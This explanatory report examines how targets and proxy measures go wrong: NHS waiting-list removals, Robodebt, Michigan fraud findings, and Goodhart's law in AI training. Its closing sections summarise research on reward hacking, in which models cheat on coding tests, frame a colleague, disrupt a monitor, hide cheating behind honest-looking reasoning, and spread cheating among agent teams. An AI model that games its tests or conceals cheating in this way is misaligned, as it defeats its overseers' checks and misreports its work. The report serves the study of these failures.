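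RNZ's *How many of the government's 9 key targets has it achieved?* explains that each agency also rates its own progress. The emissions target has the top rating, "on track", because projections are within both limits. In July 2026, however, the independent Climate Change Commission warned that emissions were falling too slowly and that key goals for the next decade were at heightened risk, according to Reuters' *New Zealand climate goals at risk as emissions progress stalls, report says* (2026). The two assessments cover partly different periods, so both could be right.

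The targets may not last until 2030. Luxon's coalition lost its majority in the 2026 election, and Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that he would need the centrist Opportunity Party's support to remain prime minister.

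## The end and return of central targets in Britain, 2010 to 2026

Like New Zealand, Britain dropped its central targets after a change of government and later brought them back. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010 and within months abolished Public Service Agreements and Blair's Delivery Unit. David Cameron, the new prime minister, argued that such targets made officials answer to Whitehall instead of the public. Departments instead published business plans, which listed actions with deadlines, such as passing a law by a certain month, and indicators of cost and results without target levels. Ministers hoped that citizens would use the published data to press for better services. But a department could complete every action in its plan without improving any service.

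Targets never quite disappeared from the health service. In June 2010 the coalition stopped enforcing the 18-week limit on waits for planned treatment. The share of waiting cases within the limit fell from 91.1 per cent in March 2010 to 89.5 per cent a year later, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026). In 2012 ministers introduced a standard of 92 per cent, and by March 2013 the share had reached 94.2 per cent. The standard stayed in force, but it did not keep waits short through years of slow budget growth and rising demand, and by March 2019 the share had fallen to 86.3 per cent.

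### What counted as a Covid test

In April 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month. The Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* found that the government reached this number only by encouraging tests of low-priority cases and changing what counted as a test. Hancock announced about 122,000 tests for the final day. The government counted some 40,000 of these when it posted kits to homes or sent them to other testing sites, whether or not anyone had used them.

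Without those kits the total was about 82,000, still roughly eight times the number at the start of April. The deadline may therefore have sped up real work as well as inflating the count. Sir David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, complained in June that the government seemed to want the largest possible number "even at the expense of understanding".

The Institute for Government wanted to keep some targets. It cited the link between the four-hour A&E target and a fall in deaths, and noted that Welsh pupils fell behind English ones after Wales abolished school league tables. It recommended that ministers design targets with the people who have to meet them, and drop targets that do harm.

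### Labour's milestones

Targets appealed to later prime ministers partly because they let a government make a promise that voters could check. Rishi Sunak pledged in January 2023 that waiting lists would fall, but they were longer when he lost the 2024 election. In December 2024 his successor, Keir Starmer, published six "milestones" in the *Plan for Change*.

The milestones measured different things. The government promised 13,000 more neighbourhood police officers and support staff, which is an input, and 1.5 million new homes in England, which is an output. The goal that 75 per cent of five-year-olds should be ready to learn was closer to an outcome. For health, the government promised to meet the 92 per cent standard again. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to meet the NHS 18-week standard* (2026) gives the deadline as March 2029, with an interim target of 65 per cent by March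 2026.

### Hospital league tables

In September 2025 the government also began ranking NHS trusts in league tables, two decades after the last star ratings. Specialist hospitals took the top places, according to the BBC's *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named*. The lowest-ranked hospital, in King's Lynn, needed props to hold up its ceilings.

Each trust gets an average score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) across a set of measures, and NHS England, which runs the service, places it in one of four segments. Under its *NHS Oversight Framework*, the tables rank trusts by segment first, then by score within each segment. A trust in financial deficit cannot rise above the third segment, however good its care. In the last quarter of 2025–26, NHS England counted 108 trusts in deficit.

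This rule can place a hospital below one with a worse score. In one edition of NHS England's *Acute trust league table*, Royal Devon ranked 32nd with a score of 2.3, just above Royal Berkshire, which had a much better score of 1.89 but was in the third segment. Ministers have good reason to care about overspending, but a patient choosing a hospital could easily mistake the ranking for a comparison of care.

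The boundaries between segments also exaggerate small differences. HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment* reported that 38 trusts changed segment in one quarter, although very few of their scores changed significantly. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), published in November, criticised the tables' design. According to a digest by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), the think tank identified five problems in the latest results for acute hospitals and concluded that the tables needed a simpler and more consistent method.

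### Reaching 65 per cent

The waiting list counts *pathways*. A pathway starts when a doctor refers a patient to a consultant, so someone waiting for both a knee operation and a skin appointment is on two. At the end of March 2026 the list held 7.1 million pathways, belonging to about 6 million people. Of these, 65.3 per cent had lasted 18 weeks or less, so the NHS met its interim target of 65 per cent.

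This was the only one of five interim targets for planned and cancer care that it met, according to the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026). Only 71 of 117 acute trusts made the improvement expected of them, and 1.3 per cent of waits had lasted more than a year, against a target of less than 1 per cent.

The Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) found that 70 per cent of the year's progress came in the last two months. Hospitals had received £120 million in short-term funding and run extra evening and weekend clinics. These clinics treated real patients, though the Health Foundation doubted that hospitals could keep up the pace.

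Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said the government was on track for the fastest reduction in waiting times in the NHS's history. In NHS England's figures, the share within 18 weeks rose by 5.5 percentage points in the year to March 2026, well below the 21.2-point rise in the year to March 2009.

### Paying hospitals to check their lists

Hospitals also shortened their lists by *validation*, or checking whether each entry should still be there. Staff look for duplicates, ask patients whether they still want treatment, and have clinicians review cases. This can help everyone on the list, because it avoids wasting appointments on people who have, for example, already had private surgery.

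In 2025–26 the NHS paid hospitals £33 for each pathway they closed above an agreed baseline. The payments came to £32.5 million, which would cover about 986,000 extra closures if all the money was paid at that rate. The Department of Health says it has no central count of how many pathways validation removed.

Hospitals received the same payment for deleting a duplicate as for removing someone who still needed an operation but had missed a letter. National guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to their family doctor, and requires a letter to both the patient and the family doctor. Ministers described these safeguards to MPs but gave no figures on how often hospitals followed them.

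### How unreported removals are calculated

Most pathways leave the list when a hospital reports them as completed. The rest are known as *unreported removals*. Nobody counts them directly. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives the formula:

unreported removals = list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

The table applies it to March 2026, using the February total from Henrys's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients*.

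| | Pathways (millions) |
|---|---|
| List at the end of February | 7.22 |
| New pathways in March | +1.95 |
| Pathways reported as completed | −1.71 |
| Expected list at the end of March | 7.46 |
| Actual list at the end of March | 7.11 |
| Unreported removals | 0.35 |

Hospitals started about 240,000 more pathways than they reported completing, yet the list shrank by about 110,000. The difference is about 350,000 unreported removals. Sky News, in a report carried by Vibe 107.6, put these removals at 17.1 per cent of the total, the highest share since February 2024. If the share had been 14 per cent, the average since 2021, the list would have shrunk by only about 40,000.

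Such a residual includes both treated and untreated patients. If a hospital treats someone in February but records it after the monthly deadline, the case disappears from the list without appearing as completed. Duplicates, missed first appointments and new computer systems have the same effect. Hospitals had recorded a reason for 113,000 unreported removals in 2025, and in 49 per cent of these the patient had started treatment. These 113,000 cases are probably under 4 per cent of the total and may not be typical.

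Not all completed pathways end in treatment either. A hospital can mark a pathway complete when a consultant decides against treatment, or when the patient declines it or dies. NHS England found that only about half of the reported completions in the same data were for patients starting treatment, almost the same share as among the unreported removals.

The removals could have decided whether the NHS met its target. If about 33,000 more cases had been waiting over 18 weeks, the result would have fallen below 65 per cent, and the month's unreported removals were more than ten times that number. The published totals do not show how long the removed patients had waited, or how many still needed care.

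### The complaint and the reply

Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, took the complaint to the Office for Statistics Regulation in June 2026. His annex, *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals*, lists 26 attempts by MPs from three parties to find out who was leaving the list and why. By his count, only four got an answer to the question asked. The MPs wanted to know how many patients had left without treatment, whether anyone had told them, and how many had later gone back on the list. The last question matters because a patient who had already waited a year could return on a new referral and be recorded as having waited only a short time.

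Independent analysts had raised similar concerns. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) found that in May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new ones, even though the list was falling. The King's Fund, a think tank, attributed the fall between September 2024 and May 2025 to a rise in unreported removals. After the March result, experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* said such removals accounted for most of that month's improvement.

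NHS England replied that validation was routine and did not cause patients to miss out on care. Its head statistician, Chris Roebuck, quoted in Vibe 107.6's *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, said that unreported removals had made up around 15 per cent of removals "for decades" and were lower than before the pandemic. The figures go back only to October 2015, but they support the comparison with the period before the pandemic, when the average was 17 per cent. In the Commons, the minister Karin Smyth said that over 85 per cent of removals were "a result of patient care", according to Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026). Her statement is misleading if listeners understand "care" to mean treatment.

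The reply shows that March's share was not unusual by older standards, but it doesn't explain why the share rose in the month of the deadline, while hospitals were being paid to close pathways. The Health Foundation thought extra validation ahead of the target was part of the reason. That validation could have been careful checking that hospitals should have done earlier, but the available figures cannot distinguish this from gaming.

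### What a statistics regulator can do

The Office for Statistics Regulation checks official statistics against a code of practice. It is part of the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament and is independent of ministers. In March 2026 the regulator decided that the waiting-time figures should keep their accredited status, but Tuohy-Smith, in *Compliance review of NHS England’s Referral to Treatment (RTT) statistics*, asked for more openness about unreported removals.

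Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, replied to Andrew in July. The office found that the statistics "only partially meet" the needs Andrew had described, because they do not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who returns to the list. The statistics were designed to monitor the 18-week standard, which they can do properly without showing why the list is shrinking.

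The regulator's pressure has had some effect. NHS England published its explanation of unreported removals in April and added them to its national data series. Its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* page also announced a nine-week effort to improve hospitals' records in summer and autumn 2026, with a planned study of why these removals happen. The page gives no results from the study.

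Publishing a reason for every removal from the waiting list would make gaming easier to spot. If removals for "no longer needs treatment" jumped each March and many of those patients were back on the list in May, MPs would have a specific pattern to ask about. But hospital staff would choose the reason, just as clerks in Phoenix chose the appointment date a veteran had supposedly asked for. China uses automatic monitors to measure air pollution, but no such monitor can record whether a patient still needs surgery.

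A statistics regulator cannot search a hospital's records for false entries, withdraw the £33 payment or change the target. The Audit Commission used to do some of that checking, including spot checks of waiting lists in 2002. The coalition announced the Commission's abolition in 2010, the same year it ended Public Service Agreements. A modern equivalent could telephone a random sample of patients removed from waiting lists and ask whether they had been treated. This would also help estimate how many removals were wrong, a figure neither the government nor the opposition has.

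### After the deadline

The headline figure held up after March. It was 65.8 per cent in June 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026), although the list had grown again to about 7.3 million pathways and two trusts had sent no data. By September, however, RCS England, the surgeons' professional body, reported that the number of waits of more than a year was over 17 per cent higher than in March. The target for these waits had expired in March without a replacement, which may have led hospitals to give these patients less priority, but referrals were also rising.

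The next national target is 70 per cent by March 2027. In 2025 the Health Foundation expected that by July 2029 it would take just over 20 weeks to treat 92 per cent of patients, according to the BBC's *Flagship NHS pledge hanging in the balance*. By October 2026 its estimate had risen to 35 weeks, as Kirby (2026) reported in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*. Both forecasts extend recent trends, and the size of the revision shows how sensitive they are to a few months of data. The Institute for Government also thought the government unlikely to meet its NHS goals, because it was making competing demands on the service (*Performance Tracker 2026*, 2026).

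The NHS has previously improved waiting times faster than it now needs to. Between August 2007 and March 2010, the share of waits within 18 weeks rose from 57.2 to 91.1 per cent, a gain of 34 percentage points in 31 months. From June 2026, it needs to gain 26 points in 33 months to meet its target, but its budget is growing more slowly than it did between 2007 and 2010.

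## When agencies build their objectives into software, 2013 to 2026

A clerk removing names from a hospital waiting list can notice that a patient still needs surgery. Software applies its designers' rule to every case, so an agency that automates a decision has to get the rule right beforehand or keep people who can correct it.

Automated systems can fail for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, such as saving money when the agency exists to pay people what they are due. They may have made false assumptions about how the data relate to people's lives. Or the agency may have removed the officials who would have noticed the errors, or ignored those who did.

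### The savings promised from Robodebt

In May 2015 the Australian government announced a package of welfare checks that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted on a law blog as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), traces the plan to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits.

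The department compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and found 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years. A discrepancy between the two figures doesn't prove an overpayment, but officials assumed that recipients owed a huge sum. Staff had already been reviewing the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year, and the inquiry thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money.

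Success therefore meant a budget saving, which could not show whether people were receiving what the law entitled them to.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only a total for the period an employer reported, often a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

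Suppose a benefit is worth A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights.

| While she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income each fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$300 |
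| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$2,600, to which the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty. Her uneven income was typical. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that only about 5 per cent of people on the main unemployment and adult student benefits had a stable income over the year.

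Deanna Amato's case helped to end the practice. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned A$24,811 from a café in the year she began studying. The department averaged this to A$949.05 a fortnight and told her she owed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. Its letters went to an old address, and she learned of the debt only after the government had taken her A$1,709.87 tax refund. After she sued, the department obtained records from her employer and her bank, which showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

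The official who handled Amato's case searched her file and telephoned her twice, but departmental instructions ruled out using the income she had originally declared unless she could verify it. A later quality check corrected a wrong date and then averaged her income again. Staff checks could not fix the wrong model because staff had to apply it. The problem also extended beyond Robodebt. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a separate method of spreading income across fortnights that the agency also used unlawfully.

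### Removing the staff checks

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only prompted a compliance officer to review the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

The savings depended on using as few staff as possible. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It had previously reviewed about that many files a year. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts during this phase.

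In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

### How officials handled the warnings

Many people noticed the problem. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and stated that no new law was required.

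In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed them on why it contradicted the old one, they gave him a false explanation. He concluded in his report that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report against their critics. When tribunal members overturned individual debts because averaging did not prove the money was owed, the department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. In 2018 a law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

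The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not prove a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. At a press conference published by the Department of Social Services, the prime minister quoted the inquiry's estimate that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the planned savings at A$4.7 billion, well above the original budget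 forecast.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind promised savings, publish the rules their software follows, and listen to front-line staff. It also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The anti-corruption commission found that the changes to the budget process and dealings with the Ombudsman had taken effect. But an opinion article in The New Daily complained in April 2026 that the legal framework and the audit body still did not exist. It described assessments in which a human reviewer could only order the system to make the decision again.

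### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that looked for overpayments and also determined that claimants had committed fraud, a more serious accusation that requires intent. The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that an early review of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent. The full review covered 62,784 cases in which claimants had not appealed, and its results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

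| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases the agency had overpaid people who had not meant to deceive it, so these figures do not mean that 85 per cent had received the right amount. The model's main fault was to treat a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty. In other cases it made a mistake similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the model counted them against weeks when the claimants had claimed benefits but had not earned those wages.

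Findings that involved an investigator were reversed less often, which suggests that human checks helped, but the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. More than two in five of the investigators' findings were still wrong.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for its own errors. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund receiving penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Officials could not tell from the rising balance that the accusations were false, though the growth does not show that anyone designed the system to raise money.

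### When cost stood in for need

An accurate model can also do harm if its objective is wrong. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. One widely used algorithm ranked patients by the likely cost of their care, which seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sick people generally cost more to treat.

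In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores with patients' medical records at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore scored them as if they needed less help.

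Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those whose scores qualified them for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5 per cent if patients with the same score were equally sick. They also found that Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Working with the manufacturer, they tried a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. They did not test whether patients became healthier.

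A human reviewer would have struggled to spot this fault in any single case, because a low score for one patient looks like an ordinary judgement. Researchers found it only when they compared thousands of scores with a separate measure of illness.

The study covered only one algorithm at one hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also notes. But the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a follow-up guide, says that predicting the wrong thing is far more common than the better-known problem of training on too few people from one group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* has since used the cost example to test a method for comparing possible objectives before anyone builds a full system. The method needed only 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased objective.

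### Where automation has helped

China's automatic pollution monitors made the official readings much more reliable. They were designed to give accurate readings, which was close to what the public needed, and they measured pollution directly rather than inferring it from other data.

Software can also help by choosing which cases officials should examine, as Australia's data-matching did before Robodebt. Michigan has kept using software to screen unemployment claims for possible fraud. For six weeks in spring 2020, a sequencing error allowed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to pay new claims before screening them. The agency fixed the error that May. Holding a suspicious claim for investigation is a much smaller step than declaring the claimant guilty. The agency's account does not show how much fraud the screening prevented.

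### Setting and checking the objectives of AI agents

Governments are starting to use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and choose some of the steps themselves. The main American rules cover AI in general. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit. Agencies had to write down each system's purpose and expected benefit, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. But an agency's own chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

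Checks on German agencies' systems tended to stop once a project was approved. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data protection and security staff could veto a project, but they usually became involved only when something changed, such as the kind of data it used. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular. Some said they had scaled projects back before showing them to the compliance staff. The six interviewees were all recruited from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and they cannot represent the whole German government. Still, approval at the start is poorly suited to an agent whose behaviour may vary from case to case.

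A more basic problem is that designers settle trade-offs before any official sees a case. Suppose 500 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. At one setting, software flags 400 of these and 900 honest claims. At a more cautious setting, it flags 250 fraudulent claims and 150 honest ones. The cautious setting spares 750 honest claimants an investigation but misses 150 more fraudulent claims. An official who reviews flagged claims one at a time can clear an honest claimant but cannot change the setting or see the fraudulent claims the software missed.

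In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls reliance on such late reviews the "oversight fallacy". He wants elected officials to authorise the main trade-offs openly and to write limits on the objective into contracts with suppliers, much as administrative law limits the powers a legislature delegates. His main example is an imaginary city, but Amato's case supports his point, because her reviewers had no power to reject averaging. He may underrate review, however, since investigators' findings in Michigan were reversed about half as often as the computer's.

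*New development* (2026), an article on principal-agent problems, identifies three relationships in which responsibility can also become unclear: between an official and the AI agent, between senior officials and the junior staff who use it, and between the government and the company that built it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), Schmitz and Bryson argue that such gaps in responsibility result from design decisions and are not an unavoidable effect of AI. They want a named chain of human responsibility and staff who can check that the system works.

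Schmitz and Bryson also see a risk in replacing many officials with one system, even an accurate one. Officials differ in their moral judgement, so some will question an instruction that others accept. During Robodebt, at least one front-line worker took her concerns to the head of the department. Her warning did not stop the scheme, so such staff are useful only if somebody with the power to change the system must respond to them.

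## How trained AI systems exploit their objectives, 2016 to 2026

Officials wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, so a lawyer could read it and see what was wrong, but nobody writes the rules that a trained AI model follows. Its developers choose a score, and training software adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until it scores well. Sometimes a model scores well in a way its developers did not want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In a well-known early case, from 2016, an AI agent played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recounts that the agent, which earned points for hitting checkpoints, learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race.

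### How developers train a model against a score

To train a chatbot, developers usually start by having a model predict the next word in a vast amount of text. People then compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one in each pair. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and gives each new answer a score. The training software repeatedly has the chatbot produce many answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For programming tasks the score can be simpler, such as whether the code passes a set of tests.

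Both scores are proxies. Someone with a medical question wants a correct answer, but a rater picks the answer that looks correct, and the reward model only predicts what the rater would pick. A chatbot might raise its score by sounding confident without being right more often.

Maier and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which a model does what its score rewards, from a failure to learn the objective. Even if the score measures the task perfectly, a model may be too small to represent the best behaviour, its training may stop too soon, or its examples may be unrepresentative. For instance, a vision model that learned to recognise insects from nature photographs may fail when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate leaves with insects.

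### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that relying on a measure can break its link with the goal.

In the *regressional* mechanism, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors noise that raised them. Suppose that employment offices' true quality and the noise in their scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and vary equally. An office that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points above average in true quality. England's hospital league tables probably have this problem, since many trusts changed segment without a significant change in score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Choosing by such a score is still better than choosing at random.

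The *extremal* mechanism appears when a measure reaches values far outside the range where people first observed its link with the goal. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a hurricane, so a damage forecast based on it will be wrong when it matters most. Mid Staffordshire is a reasonable public-sector example. Lower spending at an ordinary hospital may reflect less waste, but this trust cut staff while patients were going without basic care.

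In the *causal* mechanism, the overseer's own action changes the link between the measure and the goal. Building many windmills in an area because it is windy may slow the wind there. Similarly, the Bank of England's rule changes in 1971 upset the old link between M3, a measure of Britain's money supply, and incomes and prices.

The *adversarial* mechanism requires someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect the reward. The clerks in Phoenix who disguised veterans' waiting times did much the same.

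These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. A larger sample reduces noise but would not have stopped the clerks. In AI training, the regressional and extremal mechanisms can occur without any cunning by the model, because the training software reinforces whatever scores well.

### When further optimisation does harm

The damage a flawed score does depends partly on how often it is very wrong, which statisticians describe by the *tail* of the error's distribution. If the tail is thin, large errors quickly become too rare to matter much, but if it is heavy, they remain common enough to dominate the highest scores.

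Suppose a developer has a large pool of draft answers, half of them good (worth 10 points each) and half poor (worth nothing). A reward model gives each answer a score equal to its true value plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only answers that score above a cut-off. The table shows what share of the kept answers are good for three kinds of error. All three have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so before selection the scores have the same correlation with quality, about 0.76.

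| Cut-off | Normal error (thinnest tail) | Exponential error | Power-law error (heaviest tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 91% | 96% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 77% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 63% |
| 110 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 57% |

In the exponential column, an error becomes ten times rarer with every 10 extra points. A good answer is therefore ten times as likely to pass as a poor one whatever the cut-off, so raising it brings no benefit. In the power-law column, the chance of an error above x points is (5/x)³, for x of 5 or more. To pass a cut-off of 30, a good answer needs an error above 20, which happens once in 64 times, and a poor one needs an error above 30, which happens once in 216. So 216 good answers pass for every 64 poor ones, which makes 77 per cent of passing answers good. At a cut-off of 110, the chances are 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 10,648, so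 passing is very weak evidence of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results about Goodhart's law for several families of distributions. They call the law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. If the goal and the error (the difference between the measure and the goal) are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a fixed maximum and the error follows a power law, that correlation becomes negative, and the average value of the goal rises and then falls.

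For heavy-tailed errors they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

Even a correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no more narrowly than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995.

Even in the power-law column, the share of good answers never falls below 50 per cent. When the error is independent of quality, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one, so selection cannot do worse than a random choice. But selection can do worse if bad options tend to have larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed this in a simulated recommendation system whose measure of satisfaction underestimated how far past recommendations shape what a user asks for next.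 They tried 100,000 settings. The measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986. The best available true satisfaction was 56,539. They do not present this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the error to depend on the goal. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among options that score above a high cut-off m is approximately

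m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, raising the cut-off by one point raises the goal by about 0.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure disappears among the top scorers.

They also built a heavy-tailed example in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. As the cut-off rises, the goal's value falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. Doubling the cut-off cuts the value to a quarter for one setting of their tail parameter, and to a sixteenth for a setting with a thinner tail. The outcome therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the weight of the tail.

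Researchers had seen this rise and fall in language models before these proofs. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's ratings of its answers rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's ratings kept rising. This problem was less severe with larger reward models. The systems were far weaker than today's and no humans judged the final answers, but the researchers could see where the peak was because they had a second score that the training did not use.

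### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they found that most of their models learned to hack, but that wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One small model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials testing whether it would frame a colleague, but in only 4 per cent of trials testing whether it would disrupt a monitor. The colleague test accounted for most of the overall increase in misbehaviour compared with models that had the same training but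 no opportunity to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a common training penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour, could make cheating harder to spot. Some models trained with it cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, although these models misbehaved less in the other tests. The researchers did not have access to Claude or the details of Anthropic's training, so they could not tell why their results were weaker. Anthropic's finding seems real, but it does not apply equally to every model and test.

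### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams that share their work, which gives cheating another way to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

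Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone also cheated more often when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, with 30 out of 68 doing so.

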